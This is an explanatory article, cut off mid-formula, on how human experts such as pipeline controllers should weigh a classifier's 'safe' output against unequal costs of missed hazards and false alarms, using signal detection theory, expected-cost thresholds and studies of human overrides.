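# Unequal error costs and cautious overrides by experts who work with an AI classifier

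## The monitoring task and the terms used to describe errors

Safety-critical monitoring means watching something, such as a pipeline or a patient, for signs of a hazard and deciding case by case whether to act. A classifier, a program that sorts each case into one of a few classes, now often assesses the case first, and a human expert makes the final decision. Missing a hazard and raising a false alarm rarely do equal harm. An unnoticed leak can pollute a coastline, while a false alarm leads to an inspection and some lost production. This gives the expert a reason to choose the high-risk class (the label for cases in which a hazard, fault, threat or disease is present) even when the classifier's output was "safe".

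*Supervisory Control and Data Acquisition (SCADA) in Liquid Pipelines* (2006), a safety study by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes how pipeline controllers work. Sensors along the line send data in real time to a remote site, where people watch the readings and operate the pipeline's equipment. Suppose a classifier labels the pressure trace from one stretch of pipe "safe", but the controller thinks the trace looks slightly off. Should the controller raise the alarm anyway, and do people in that position in fact raise it? One answer to the second question is that experts favour the high-risk class whatever the classifier's output.

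The error rates of existing classifiers for this job are hard to establish. Suleiman, Serpoosh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Near-Perfect Accuracy Claims in Machine-Learning-Based Leak Detection for Two-Phase Pipelines*, re-examined one with a published accuracy of 100%. It classifies five-second stretches of pressure data from a six-metre laboratory loop of air and water, where experimenters can open small holes to create leaks. The original evaluation tested the classifier on flow conditions that were also used in training. When Suleiman and colleagues held out each of fifteen flow conditions in turn, the classifier missed 10.2% of the stretches with a leak and raised an alarm on 34.1% of those without one. These figures come from one rig and don't transfer to a working pipeline, but they give the controller a legitimate reason to doubt a "safe" classification, because the classifier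 may do much worse on flow conditions that weren't in its training data and its output doesn't indicate this.

### Four outcomes in 10,000 cases

Each case either contains a hazard or does not, and is labelled either high-risk or safe. A hazardous case labelled high-risk is a true alarm, and one labelled safe is a missed detection (a false negative, in statistics). A harmless case labelled high-risk is a false alarm (a false positive), and one labelled safe is a correct "safe". These terms apply to both the classifier's output and the expert's final decision, which can differ.

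In a cautious override, an expert chooses the high-risk class when the classifier's output was "safe". This either corrects a missed detection or turns a correct "safe" into a false alarm. Experts can also override an alarm by choosing "safe", which either corrects a false alarm or creates a missed detection.

Now take 10,000 cases, 200 of them hazardous, and a classifier that catches 90% of the hazards and clears 90% of the harmless cases.

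| Classifier's output | Hazard present | No hazard | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "High-risk" | 180 true alarms | 980 false alarms | 1,160 |
| "Safe" | 20 missed detections | 8,820 correct "safe" outputs | 8,840 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The base rate, the share of all monitored cases in which the hazard is present, is 2%. The positive predictive value, the share of the classifier's alarms that are true, is 180 out of 1,160, or 15.5%. This is low even though the classifier gets 90% of each kind of case right, because a tenth of the 9,800 cases without a hazard is much more than nine tenths of the 200 cases with one. Of the 8,840 "safe" outputs, 20 hide a hazard, which is 0.23%, or one in 442. An expert who overrode a "safe" output picked at random would therefore raise a false alarm 441 times out of 442. Whether such an override could still be worth doing depends on the cost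 ratio, which is the cost of one missed detection divided by the cost of one false alarm. This ratio determines the cost-minimising threshold, the probability of hazard above which choosing the high-risk class has the lower expected cost.

The false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless cases that set off an alarm, is easy to confuse with the share of alarms that are false. In the table the first is 10% and the second is 84.5%. Suleiman and colleagues confuse the two when they warn in their introduction of a classifier that "triggers one in three alarms falsely". Their 34.1% is the share of sound stretches that set off an alarm. Two thirds of the stretches in their data had a leak, so only about 16% of the alarms on the rig were false. If the same classifier were used on a line where 2% of stretches leak, with the same error rates, about 95% of its alarms would be false. The share of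 "safe" outputs that were wrong would fall from about 24% on the rig to about 0.3% on that line. A controller who learned on the rig to distrust "safe" outputs would therefore distrust them too much on the line, even though the classifier was the same.

### Compliance and reliance

Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguishes two responses to a warning system. Compliance means acting on the classifier's alarm. Reliance means refraining from action when the classifier gives no alarm, so an expert who makes a cautious override is not relying on it. The separate names are useful because the two responses should depend on different facts. How readily a controller acts on alarms should depend on the positive predictive value, 15.5% in the table. How readily the controller leaves a "safe" trace alone should depend on the share of "safe" outputs that miss a hazard,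 0.23%.

People don't keep compliance and reliance entirely separate. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), 32 undergraduates tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge. The gauge failed, meaning it left its safe range, in half of the trials. Three of the four groups had an aid that gave spoken alerts. One group's aid was perfect. Another's caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without one. The third's never gave a false alert but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

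The students with the silent aid often overrode it cautiously. They reported a failure in 95% of the trials in which the aid had missed one and in 18% of the trials in which nothing was wrong. They had good reason to do this, because a failure had occurred in 32 of the 72 trials in which the aid was silent, and the experimenters had told them what kind of error to expect. An operator has far less reason to override a classifier when only one in 442 of its "safe" outputs misses a hazard.

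The group with the false alarms had an aid that never missed a failure, so its silence was always correct, and they accepted that silence about as often as the students with the perfect aid did (92% against 93%). Yet they tracked the target worse than the perfect-aid group, even in trials where the aid stayed silent. Dixon and colleagues' explanation is that they kept looking over at the gauge. If that is right, reliance can fall without any rise in overrides, and a study that counts only overrides will miss distrust that leads people to check the gauge.

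### The sensitivity index and the criterion

An expert who often chooses the high-risk class may be good at spotting hazards, or may just be inclined to choose that class. Signal detection theory, which grew out of statistics and the study of perception in the early 1950s, can distinguish the two. In the standard version, which Wixted (2026) sets out in *Signal Detection Theory*, the observer reduces everything about a case to one quantity, the strength of the evidence for a hazard. Because evidence is noisy, its strength varies among harmless cases, following a bell-shaped distribution. Hazardous cases have a distribution of the same shape and width but with a higher average, and the two distributions overlap. The observer sets a cutoff strength, called the criterion, and puts every case above it in the high-risk class.

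The sensitivity index, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two bells in standard deviations. It measures how well a person or system separates hazardous from safe cases, apart from any leaning towards one answer. The criterion measures how much evidence a person requires before choosing the high-risk class, so a lower criterion means more caution. Both follow from two observable numbers, the hit rate (the share of hazardous cases that the person puts in the high-risk class) and the false-alarm rate:

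d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

criterion = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. About 84% of the curve lies below a point one standard deviation above the mean, so z(0.84) is about 1, and by symmetry z(0.16) is about −1. An expert with a hit rate of 0.84 and a false-alarm rate of 0.16 therefore has a d′ of 1 − (−1) = 2 and a criterion of 0. Wixted uses these rates for a person who tries to recognise faces, and pairs them with a second person who says "yes" much more readily. The same two pairs of rates can describe one hazard expert before and after a decision to be more careful. Applied to the 10,000 cases, and leaving the classifier out of it for now, they give:

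| | Criterion 0 | Criterion −1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hit rate | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| d′ | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Hazards caught, of 200 | 168 | 196 |
| False alarms, of 9,800 harmless cases | 1,568 | 4,900 |

The more cautious setting catches 28 more hazards and raises 3,332 more false alarms, about 119 for each extra hazard. The expert's ability to tell hazards from safe cases does not change. Overall accuracy drops from 84% to 51%, but labelling all 10,000 cases "safe" would be 98% accurate and catch no hazards, which is a good reason not to judge monitoring by accuracy.

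A criterion of 0 is neutral, midway between the bells, but it isn't necessarily the right one. In *Signal Detection Theory*, a handbook chapter that shares its title with Wixted's article, Landy notes that for baggage screeners and radiologists a miss can be disastrous, which favours a low criterion, but targets are rare, which favours a high one. Landy also measures the criterion from a different starting point, the centre of the harmless bell, and this can flip its sign. For example, an observer with 47 hits in 60 trials with a signal and 21 false alarms in 60 without has a d′ of 1.17 either way, but a criterion of 0.39 in Landy's version and −0.20 in Wixted's. The same person can therefore look reluctant in one paper and slightly cautious in another.

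Real experts fit the equal-width model only roughly. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, asked 31 professional airport screeners to work normally in some blocks of images and, in others, to pass a bag only if they could recognise every object in it as harmless. The researchers excluded ten screeners who barely changed their behaviour. Among the rest, the hit rate for familiar prohibited items rose from 0.79 to 0.90 and the false-alarm rate from 0.09 to 0.25, as expected with a lower criterion. But d′ also fell, from 2.25 to 2.01. Eye tracking showed no sign that the screeners were searching worse. A more likely explanation is that prohibited items vary in difficulty, which makes the bell curve for hazardous cases wider than the one for harmless cases. A measure that allowed for this stayed about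 constant. A modest fall in d′ among experts who have become more cautious is therefore weak evidence that their judgement got worse.

### What the label "safe" leaves out

A classifier also has something like a criterion. It computes a score for each case and switches its output from "safe" to "high-risk" at its operating threshold. Dixon and colleagues note that the system's designer usually chooses this threshold. An operator who reads "safe" can't tell from that word where the threshold is or how close the score was to it.

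This matters because classifiers differ a lot in which way they lean. The leak classifier's error rates at unseen flow conditions give a d′ of 1.68 and a criterion of −0.43, a clear leaning towards alarm. *SigmaMedStat* (2026) describes a classifier with the opposite leaning, which sorts the alarms of intensive-care monitors into real and false ones. On 498 records, it labelled 65 of the 158 real alarms as safe and 52 of the 340 false alarms as real, which gives a d′ of 1.25 and a criterion of 0.40. This leaning seems to have been unintended. *SigmaMedStat* attributes it to the larger number of false alarms in the data, which made the model tend to label an alarm false when it was uncertain, and concludes that clinical use would need a threshold that favours catching real alarms. At a base rate of 2%, about 1% of this classifier's "safe" outputs would be wrong, three times the share for the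 leak classifier. The difference comes partly from its lower d′ and partly from its threshold, and an expert can't learn either from the label alone.

The problem also arises outside hospitals. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) examines security operations centres, where analysts sort warnings of computer intrusion. It observes that thresholds that account for error costs typically stay inside the model, where analysts can't see them. An analyst may then add caution that the designer has already built in, or accept a "safe" label based on a threshold that no one adjusted for error costs.

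Displaying the probability avoids this problem. With an operating threshold of 50%, a trace with a 30% chance of a leak and a trace with a 0.1% chance are both labelled "safe", and the 0.23% in the table is an average over traces this different. An operator who sees the two percentages can raise the alarm on one and leave the other alone. This helps only if the percentages are about right. Of the 117 errors in *SigmaMedStat*, 85 came with more than 80% confidence in the wrong class. In one, the patient's heart had stopped, and the classifier classified the alarm as false with 99.35% confidence. A nurse who saw that number would have had less reason to check the patient than one who saw only the label.

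### What different kinds of evidence can show

A high rate of cautious overrides doesn't by itself show that experts ignore the classifier or override it too often. Experts who ignored it would choose the high-risk class equally often after "safe" and "high-risk" outputs on comparable cases. Whether they override too often depends on how many hazards missed by the classifier the overrides catch, and how many false alarms they add.

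Experiments can supply most of these numbers. The researcher knows the truth about every case and can present each case with the classifier's output, without it, or with deliberately wrong output, then compute d′ and the criterion for each condition. However, experiments are less realistic than actual work. Half of the trials in Dixon and colleagues' study contained a failure, half of the bags in Sterchi and colleagues' test contained a prohibited item, and nobody was hurt when a participant missed a failure or a prohibited item.

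Records of real decisions have the true base rates and stakes, but often lack the truth about cases that nobody followed up. *Operational machine learning for remote spectroscopic detection of CH4 point sources* (Růžička, Mateo-García and colleagues, 2025) describes a United Nations system in which a model proposes methane leaks in satellite images and analysts check the proposals. In eleven months the system processed about 25,000 scenes, and the analysts verified 2,851 leaks. Such a record does not include leaks that both the model and the analysts missed. Analysts can dismiss alarms by checking the model's proposals, but a cautious override requires someone to look at what the model did not flag.

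Interviews can show why people override a classifier, including fear of blame or a bad experience with an earlier system, but they are a poor guide to how often people do it. Incident reports begin with a harmful event. According to the NTSB, controllers of the San Pedro Bay Pipeline in California received the first of a series of leak alarms on October 1, 2021, during a release of 588 barrels of crude oil. An anchor had struck the underwater line earlier. An investigation of this kind can reconstruct what controllers did with each alarm, but it can't show how often controllers ignore alarms, because rightly ignoring a false alarm causes no accident to investigate.

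In design tests, researchers change the operating threshold, the display or the division of work and compare what people do before and after. These tests are the most direct way to find out whether showing a probability on the screen changes the number of cautious overrides. Whether a change in that number is an improvement depends on the cost ratio.

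## When overriding a classifier minimises expected cost

Suppose a controller puts the probability of a leak in one stretch of pipe at p. Choosing the high-risk class leads to a false alarm if there is no leak, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FA, where C_FA is the cost of one false alarm. Choosing "safe" leads to a missed detection if there is a leak, so its expected cost is p × C_miss. The high-risk class is cheaper when

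p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_FA

Collecting the terms with p on one side gives p × (C_FA + C_miss) > C_FA, and dividing gives the cost-minimising threshold:

p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

The same rule is simpler in odds, the probability of a hazard divided by the probability of no hazard. Dividing the first inequality by (1 − p) and by C_miss gives

p / (1 − p) > C_FA / C_miss = 1 / cost ratio

At a cost ratio of 20, choosing the high-risk class minimises expected cost when its probability exceeds 4.8% (odds of 1 to 20). The threshold is 50% at a ratio of 1 and about 1% at a ratio of 100. An expert can therefore be right to choose the high-risk class while believing the case is almost certainly harmless. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the example of a bank that blocks a large card payment even though it is probably legitimate.

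*Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the same threshold for doctors who decide whether to treat a patient, and notes that how they weigh the two harms is usually subjective and differs between clinicians and between patients. Two experts who agree on the probability can therefore decide differently without either making a mistake.

Expected cost is linear in the probability p, so an expert who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 3% should decide as if it were 2%. Uncertainty about p is therefore not in itself a reason for more caution. Often it doesn't affect the decision, because every plausible value of p lies on the same side of the threshold. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) uses this same-side check to sort donor kidneys, some of which are so hard to place that they may spoil before the normal waiting-list order produces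 a recipient. The paper treats leaving such a kidney in the normal order as twice as costly as needlessly bypassing the list, so the threshold is a one-third chance that the kidney is hard to place. Each of two models recommends an action only if its whole 99% confidence interval lies on one side of the threshold. For 93.5% of 21,574 test kidneys, at least one model made a recommendation and the other did not contradict it.

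### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that correct decisions cost nothing, but sending a crew to a real leak also costs money. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) describes an older model, from Angstrom in 1922, in which every alarm costs C, true or false, and every missed detection costs L. The threshold is then C / L. If an inspection costs 1 unit and a missed leak costs 21, the threshold is 1/21, or 4.8% again, because missing the leak costs 20 units more than catching it. The formula still works if C_miss is the extra cost of missing a hazard compared with catching it.

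It is easy to set the costs wrongly. Elkan's example is the German credit dataset, which assigns a cost of 0 to refusing a loan to a bad customer and 1 to refusing a good one. The bank's cash flow is the same in both cases, since it keeps its money. The costs include the profit forgone on the good customer but omit the loss avoided on the bad one.

The formula also assumes fixed costs, but real costs often vary from case to case. In Elkan's card example, blocking a payment gains the bank $20 if the payment is fraudulent and loses $20 if it is legitimate. Approving it loses the whole amount if it is fraudulent and earns 2% of the amount if it is legitimate. The bank should therefore block a $200 payment when the probability of fraud is above 9.8%, and a $2,000 payment when it is above 2.9%. A pipeline controller could likewise have a lower threshold for a pipe under a harbour than for one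 under a desert. If the classifier has the same operating threshold for both, the controller may be right to override it at the harbour, even without any information about the pressure trace that the classifier lacks.

Finally, the formula applies to one case at a time, but errors can affect other cases. When inspection crews are scarce, a false alarm can delay the response to a real leak elsewhere, which raises the cost of the false alarm. A missed detection can cost less than it first appears. The leak classifier that Suleiman and colleagues re-examined labels five seconds of data at a time, so it may detect a leak in the next stretch after missing it in one. If so, the only cost of the miss is a short delay.

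### The break-even cost ratio

The previous section's 10,000 cases included 200 hazards. The classifier missed 20 of them and raised 980 false alarms. If one false alarm costs 1 unit, following the classifier costs 980 units plus 20 times the cost ratio. Always choosing the high-risk class costs 9,800 units, and always choosing "safe" costs 200 times the ratio.

| Cost ratio | Follow the classifier | Always choose high-risk | Always choose "safe" |
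| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 1,080 | 9,800 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 1,380 | 9,800 | 4,000 |
| 441 | 9,800 | 9,800 | 88,200 |
| 1,000 | 20,980 | 9,800 | 200,000 |

At a cost ratio of 20, always choosing the high-risk class would cost seven times as much as following the classifier. The two policies break even at a ratio of 441, which is also the number of correct "safe" outputs for each missed detection (8,820 correct outputs divided by 20 missed detections). These numbers match because the rule is to choose the high-risk class when the odds of a hazard exceed 1 divided by the cost ratio, and the odds after a "safe" output are 1 to 441.

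For someone with no other evidence, ignoring the classifier is rational only when the cost ratio is above 441. They should then choose the high-risk class every time, even if the output is "safe". Experts who have evidence of their own should still accept a "safe" output in some cases. At a ratio of 1,000, for example, an expert should accept it if their evidence is more than 2.3 times as likely in a harmless case as in a hazardous one.

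The alarms also aren't worth acting on when the cost ratio is below 5.4, because there are 5.4 false alarms for each true one. The classifier is useful on its own only at ratios between 5.4 and 441. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* (2026) applies this kind of test to classifiers that screen patients for opioid misuse. In that test, a classifier adds clinical value only where it does better than both treating everyone and treating no one. The thresholds tested range from 5% to 50%, which correspond to cost ratios from 19 down to 1.

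A very high cost ratio doesn't justify intervening if hazards are rare enough. In *A unifying review of NDE models towards optimal decision support*, Bismut and Straub (2021) describe a hypothetical structure whose failure would cost 800 times as much as a repair. (NDE is non-destructive evaluation, or inspecting a part without damaging it.) The probability of failure is only about 0.12%, so leaving the structure alone has an expected cost of 0.94 repairs. Repairing it has an expected cost of 1.08 repairs, which includes the small risk of failure that remains afterwards. Without an inspection, the owner therefore minimises expected cost by doing nothing.

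An inspection that measures the damage lowers the expected cost to 0.65 if the owner repairs whenever the signal exceeds the best threshold for these costs. With a preset threshold about twice as high, the expected cost is 0.70. Bismut and Straub also note that an inspection has no value if no possible result would change the owner's action. Likewise, a classifier has no value above the break-even ratio if the expert has no other information.

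### How strong the expert's own evidence must be

Experts usually have evidence beyond the classifier's output. Its strength is measured by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the evidence is if there is a hazard than if there isn't. Multiplying the odds of a hazard by this ratio gives the updated odds. After a "safe" output the odds are 1 to 441, and at a cost ratio of 20 they must reach 1 to 20 to justify a cautious override. The expert's evidence must therefore have a likelihood ratio of about 22 (441 / 20). A flicker in the pressure that appears in 44% of leaks and 2% of sound stretches would be roughly at this threshold.

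After an alarm the odds are already 1 to 5.4, so the expert should accept the alarm unless the other evidence is at least 3.7 times likelier in a harmless case. Meyer and Kuchar (2020) give the general rule in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* and point out that the classifier alone determines how many times more evidence for the high-risk class an expert should demand after a "safe" output than after an alarm. For this classifier the factor is 81, whatever the cost ratio.

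If the bell-curve model holds and the cost ratio is 20, the previous section's expert, who has a d′ of 2, should override about 54 of the 8,840 "safe" outputs. About 6 of these overrides catch a hazard and 48 are false alarms, for a net saving of about 69 units. Dismissing alarms by the same rule saves about 446 units, because the classifier raises so many false ones. Together, the two kinds of override reduce the total cost from 1,380 to about 865, and most of the saving comes from dismissing alarms.

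A less able expert has less to add. Meyer and Kuchar calculate that a person with a d′ of 1 and an aid with a d′ of 2 can reach a combined d′ of at most 2.06, which is barely better than the aid alone. The person can easily make the result worse by giving their own impression too much weight.

These figures all assume that the expert's evidence is independent of the classifier's output among the hazardous cases, and separately among the harmless ones. If the pressure flicker is independent in this way, it appears in about 9 of the 20 missed leaks and in 176 of the 8,820 sound stretches labelled "safe". That is about 20 false alarms for each leak caught, which is the break-even point. But the classifier uses the same pressure data. If it also responds to the flicker, it has already caught most of the leaks that show one, and perhaps only 2 of the 20 missed leaks do. Overriding whenever the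 flicker appears would then raise 88 false alarms for each leak caught. The classifier would also have flagged some of the sound stretches with a flicker, but even if it had flagged half of them, there would be 44 false alarms per leak, more than twice the break-even number.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyses this mistake, called correlation neglect, in which a person treats their own information and the AI's as independent and so counts the shared part twice. In an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that professional radiologists treated AI predictions as independent of their own information and also gave the predictions too little weight.

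Evidence from a source that the classifier can't access, such as a phone call from someone who has seen oil on the water, comes much closer to independence. An expert may even do best in the cases where the classifier does worst, such as flow conditions missing from its training data. Byun and Wilder (2026) show in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* that when the AI's errors are negatively correlated with the human's, the human can combine the two judgments in ways that guarantee an improvement.

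### Caution applied twice

A classifier's designer can also respond to unequal costs by lowering the operating threshold. Sameni (2026), in *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves*, observes that the threshold is the only choice left after training. Suppose the designer lowers it until the classifier catches 98% of hazards and clears only 70% of harmless cases. Its d′ barely changes, from 2.56 to 2.58, but the meaning of its outputs changes a lot. At a cost ratio of 20, the two settings compare as follows:

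| | 90% caught, 90% cleared | 98% caught, 70% cleared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed detections | 20 | 4 |
| False alarms | 980 | 2,940 |
| Correct "safe" outputs per missed detection | 441 | 1,715 |
| Evidence of hazard needed to override "safe" | 22 times | 86 times |
| Evidence of safety needed to dismiss an alarm | 3.7 times | 1.3 times |
| Cost of following the classifier | 1,380 | 3,020 |

A "safe" output from the cautious setting is much stronger evidence of safety than one from a less cautious setting, because the classifier has already classified most doubtful cases as high-risk. An expert who doesn't know this, and still overrides whenever the evidence is 22 times more likely if there is a hazard than if there isn't, applies the same caution a second time.

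This means the expert with a d′ of 2 overrides about 38 "safe" outputs and catches one hazard. The false alarms cost about 14 units more than the overrides save, so the expert would have done better never to override a "safe" output. The same overriding habit saved 69 units with the original setting, even though the expert's skill and the real costs were the same. With the correct factor of 86, the expert would make about 5 overrides and save 4 or 5 units.

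Under the bell-curve model, the cautious setting is best for a classifier working alone if the cost ratio is about 350, and the original setting is best if it is about 49. If the true ratio is 20, both settings are already too cautious, so the expert can help most by dismissing alarms. At the 98% setting, fairly weak evidence of safety is enough to justify dismissing one.

Some classifiers lean towards "safe", and experts should override their "safe" outputs more readily. With the error rates of the intensive-care classifier in *SigmaMedStat*, a base rate of 2% and a cost ratio of 20, evidence only 5 times as likely under hazard as under safety would justify a cautious override. Across three classifiers, the factor required to override the same "safe" output ranges from 5 to 86.

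### When the cautious action is itself dangerous

So far a false alarm has meant an inspection and some lost production, but it can hurt people if the high-risk class leads to an emergency shutdown or an evacuation. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) notes that safety components in critical infrastructure can do harm by failing to intervene or by intervening falsely, and that the two harms differ.

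Suppose that evacuating a site costs 5 units and fully protects everyone, while a hazard that strikes before an evacuation costs 105. The threshold is 5/105, or 4.8%, the same as for a cost ratio of 20. Now suppose people may get hurt on the way out, which adds 15 units to the expected cost of every evacuation. The threshold rises to 20/105, or 19%. The cost ratio falls from 20 to 4.25, because the danger raises the cost of false alarms and also reduces the benefit of evacuating when the hazard is real. The original classifier's alarms are true 15.5% of the time, so an alarm alone no longer justifies an evacuation. Overriding a "safe" output would take evidence about 104 times as likely when there is a hazard as when there is none. If an evacuation did as much harm as the hazard, no amount of evidence would justify one.

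The numbers are invented, but people have overlooked the costs of caution in real engineering. Bismut and Straub recount that early work on aircraft inspection used models that left out false detections, on the presumption that an unnecessary repair could only make the aircraft more reliable. Heasler and Doctor objected in 1996 that unnecessary repairs cost money, which a risk-based decision has to count. Bismut and Straub add that this cost is not negligible for bridges and other large structures, and that it varies greatly with how easy it is to reach the damaged part.

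A low-cost intermediate step often makes the choice easier. If a second look costs a fiftieth as much as a false alarm and reliably reveals a hazard, then at a cost ratio of 20 it is worthwhile whenever the probability of a hazard is above 0.1%. In the 10,000 cases, the average probability of a hazard after a "safe" output is 0.23%. A controller could therefore be justified in looking again at every "safe" trace, but not in shutting the line down for any of them without new evidence.

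### Why one override does not reveal its cause

In a hypothetical case, four controllers each see the same slightly odd trace, which is three times as likely with a leak as without one. The classifier outputs "safe", and the original table gives the true figures. All four controllers raise the alarm.

Anna believes that a missed leak costs 200 times as much as a false alarm. She accepts the classifier's error rates and puts the probability of a leak at 0.7%, which is above her threshold of 0.5%. The other three have a cost ratio of 20, so their threshold is 4.8%. Ben has just had a phone call about oil on the water, and such a call is 50 times more likely if there is a leak. Even without counting the odd trace, he puts the probability at 10%. Carla doesn't trust the classifier, so she ignores its output and puts the probability at 6%. David trusts it but believes that 20% of stretches leak,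 when the true figure is 2%, so he puts the probability at 8%.

For all four controllers, the record shows that the classifier's output was "safe" and the controller chose the high-risk class. Unequal costs, private information, distrust and a mistaken belief would each lead to this choice. Anna and Ben are right to make it, given their costs and evidence. David and Carla are wrong, though Carla might be right if the classifier had not been trained on the current flow conditions.

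Asking the controllers for a probability before they decide would distinguish Anna from the others, because only she would raise the alarm at 0.7%. A researcher who knows the probabilities in a series of cases can also estimate the cost ratio from a controller's choices. A controller who raises the alarm at 5% but not at 2% behaves as if the ratio were between 19 and 49. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, study when this kind of inference is possible. Uncertain cases are more useful for estimating the ratio, because almost any ratio leads to the same decision when a leak is obvious.

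Checking the outcomes of overrides would identify Ben. About one in ten overrides based on evidence like his would catch a leak, compared with one in 148 based on the odd trace alone, regardless of what the controller believed.

Carla's distrust shows when the classifier raises an alarm, because she demands the same evidence then as after a "safe" output. The evidence Anna and David require should differ 81-fold between the two outputs. This gap is a good test of distrust because a different cost ratio or a wrong belief about the base rate multiplies both requirements by the same factor and so leaves the gap unchanged. David, who has the base rate wrong, therefore looks just like someone with a higher cost ratio until a researcher asks him for a probability or tells him the true base rate.

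The test can fail if the classifier's output changes how bad an error feels. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) models a recommendation that both provides information and adds a cost to certain errors. If Carla would feel worse about missing a leak after dismissing an alarm than after accepting a "safe" output, part of her gap would reflect that added cost rather than her trust in the classifier.

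Records of real decisions are harder to interpret than experiments because researchers can't see the experts' error costs or everything the experts knew. Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, proves that without further assumptions any pattern of choices is consistent with accurate beliefs, since unusual preferences or private information could always explain it. The paper studies bail decisions in New York City, where judges predict whether a defendant will turn up in court. Nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have turned up. Similarly, if no one follows up a "safe" trace, nobody may ever learn whether it was safe.

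The city assigned judges to defendants almost at random, so the outcomes of defendants released by more lenient judges put limits on the failure rate that those detained by stricter judges would have had if released. Rambachan also assumes that some characteristics, such as a record of missed court dates, affect a judge's view of the risk but not of the costs. Under that assumption, if a group that a judge releases has a higher failure rate than the highest possible rate for a group that the same judge detains, the judge must be making a prediction mistake. By this test, at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes.

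In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who could override an algorithm in bail decisions. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10% did better, and there are signs that they made more use of relevant private information. An average over all the judges would have hidden this group. The same person may also override well in some cases and badly in others. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* hypothesises that people average their own prediction with the algorithm's and give the algorithm a constant weight, whether or not they have information it lacks. Such a person would override too readily when they have no private information and not readily enough when they do.

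A monitoring organisation could collect the missing data itself by assigning cases to experts at random and following up a random sample of the cases that both the classifier and the expert labelled "safe". The sample would have to be large, because with the original classifier, 1,000 such follow-ups would reveal about two hazards, and fewer if the experts had already caught some by overriding the classifier.

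## Why an expert may be more or less cautious than the costs justify

The cost ratio of 20 in the pipeline example includes the costs to everyone affected. The controller bears only some of these costs, and usually a larger share for one error than for the other. After a missed leak, a controller may face an inquiry, discipline, a lawsuit and lasting regret. After a false alarm, the company pays for the inspection and the lost production, and the controller may only have to write a report.

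Suppose a missed leak costs society 20 units and the controller 10, while a false alarm costs society 1 unit and the controller 0.1. The controller's private cost ratio is then 100, so the threshold falls from 4.8% to about 1%. To override a "safe" output, the controller now needs evidence only 4.4 times as likely with a leak as without one, instead of 22 times.

If the expert with a d′ of 2 applies this private threshold to the 10,000 cases, they override about 370 "safe" outputs instead of 54. These overrides catch 12 of the classifier's 20 missed leaks instead of 6, but raise 360 false alarms instead of 48. At the social cost ratio, they cost about 120 units more than they save, whereas the 54 overrides saved a net 69. The expert also dismisses only half as many of the classifier's false alarms. The total cost rises from 865 to about 1,205 units, which is still less than the 1,380 units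 for following the classifier.

Asking this controller for a probability before each decision would reveal the cost ratio of 100, but not whether the controller is worried about the coastline or about their job.

The private ratio can also be lower than the social one. If a needless shutdown costs the controller a bonus worth 1 unit and a missed leak still costs them 10, their threshold is 9.1%, and they override too rarely.

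Lawsuits against radiologists fit the first pattern. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* cites data from 1995 in which most radiology suits in Cook County, Illinois, concerned a missed diagnosis. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology* describes British claims that mostly allege a missed or delayed diagnosis of a tumour. These cases don't prove that the private ratio is above the social one, because a missed tumour usually does more harm than an unnecessary scan, so it should lead to more lawsuits anyway.

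Hindsight is a better reason to expect a gap between how cautious experts are and how cautious the costs justify being. The radiologist Leonard Berlin, who collected the Cook County data, observed that once someone has pointed out an abnormality on an image, jurors can see it too and find it hard to excuse the expert who missed it. In a survey of breast-imaging specialists cited in *Radiologist burnout*, over 52% named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. The survey doesn't show how much that fear changes their diagnoses.

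### Costs that depend on the classifier's output

So far the private cost of an error has not depended on the classifier's output. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, by Bryce McLaughlin and Jann Spiess, lets it vary. A designer chooses the rule by which an algorithm recommends one of two actions. An expert sees the recommendation and private evidence, then decides. Designer and expert agree on the basic costs, C_FA and C_miss, but the expert bears an added cost, Δ, if they depart from the recommendation and make an error.

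| Expert's error | After a "safe" output | After an alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False alarm | C_FA + Δ_FA | C_FA |
| Missed detection | C_miss | C_miss + Δ_miss |

(The paper calls the cautious action "safe", so its "safe recommendation" is an alarm in the terms used here.)

Putting these costs into the earlier formula gives two thresholds instead of one. The expert chooses the high-risk class when

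after "safe": p > (C_FA + Δ_FA) / (C_FA + Δ_FA + C_miss)

after an alarm: p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss + Δ_miss)

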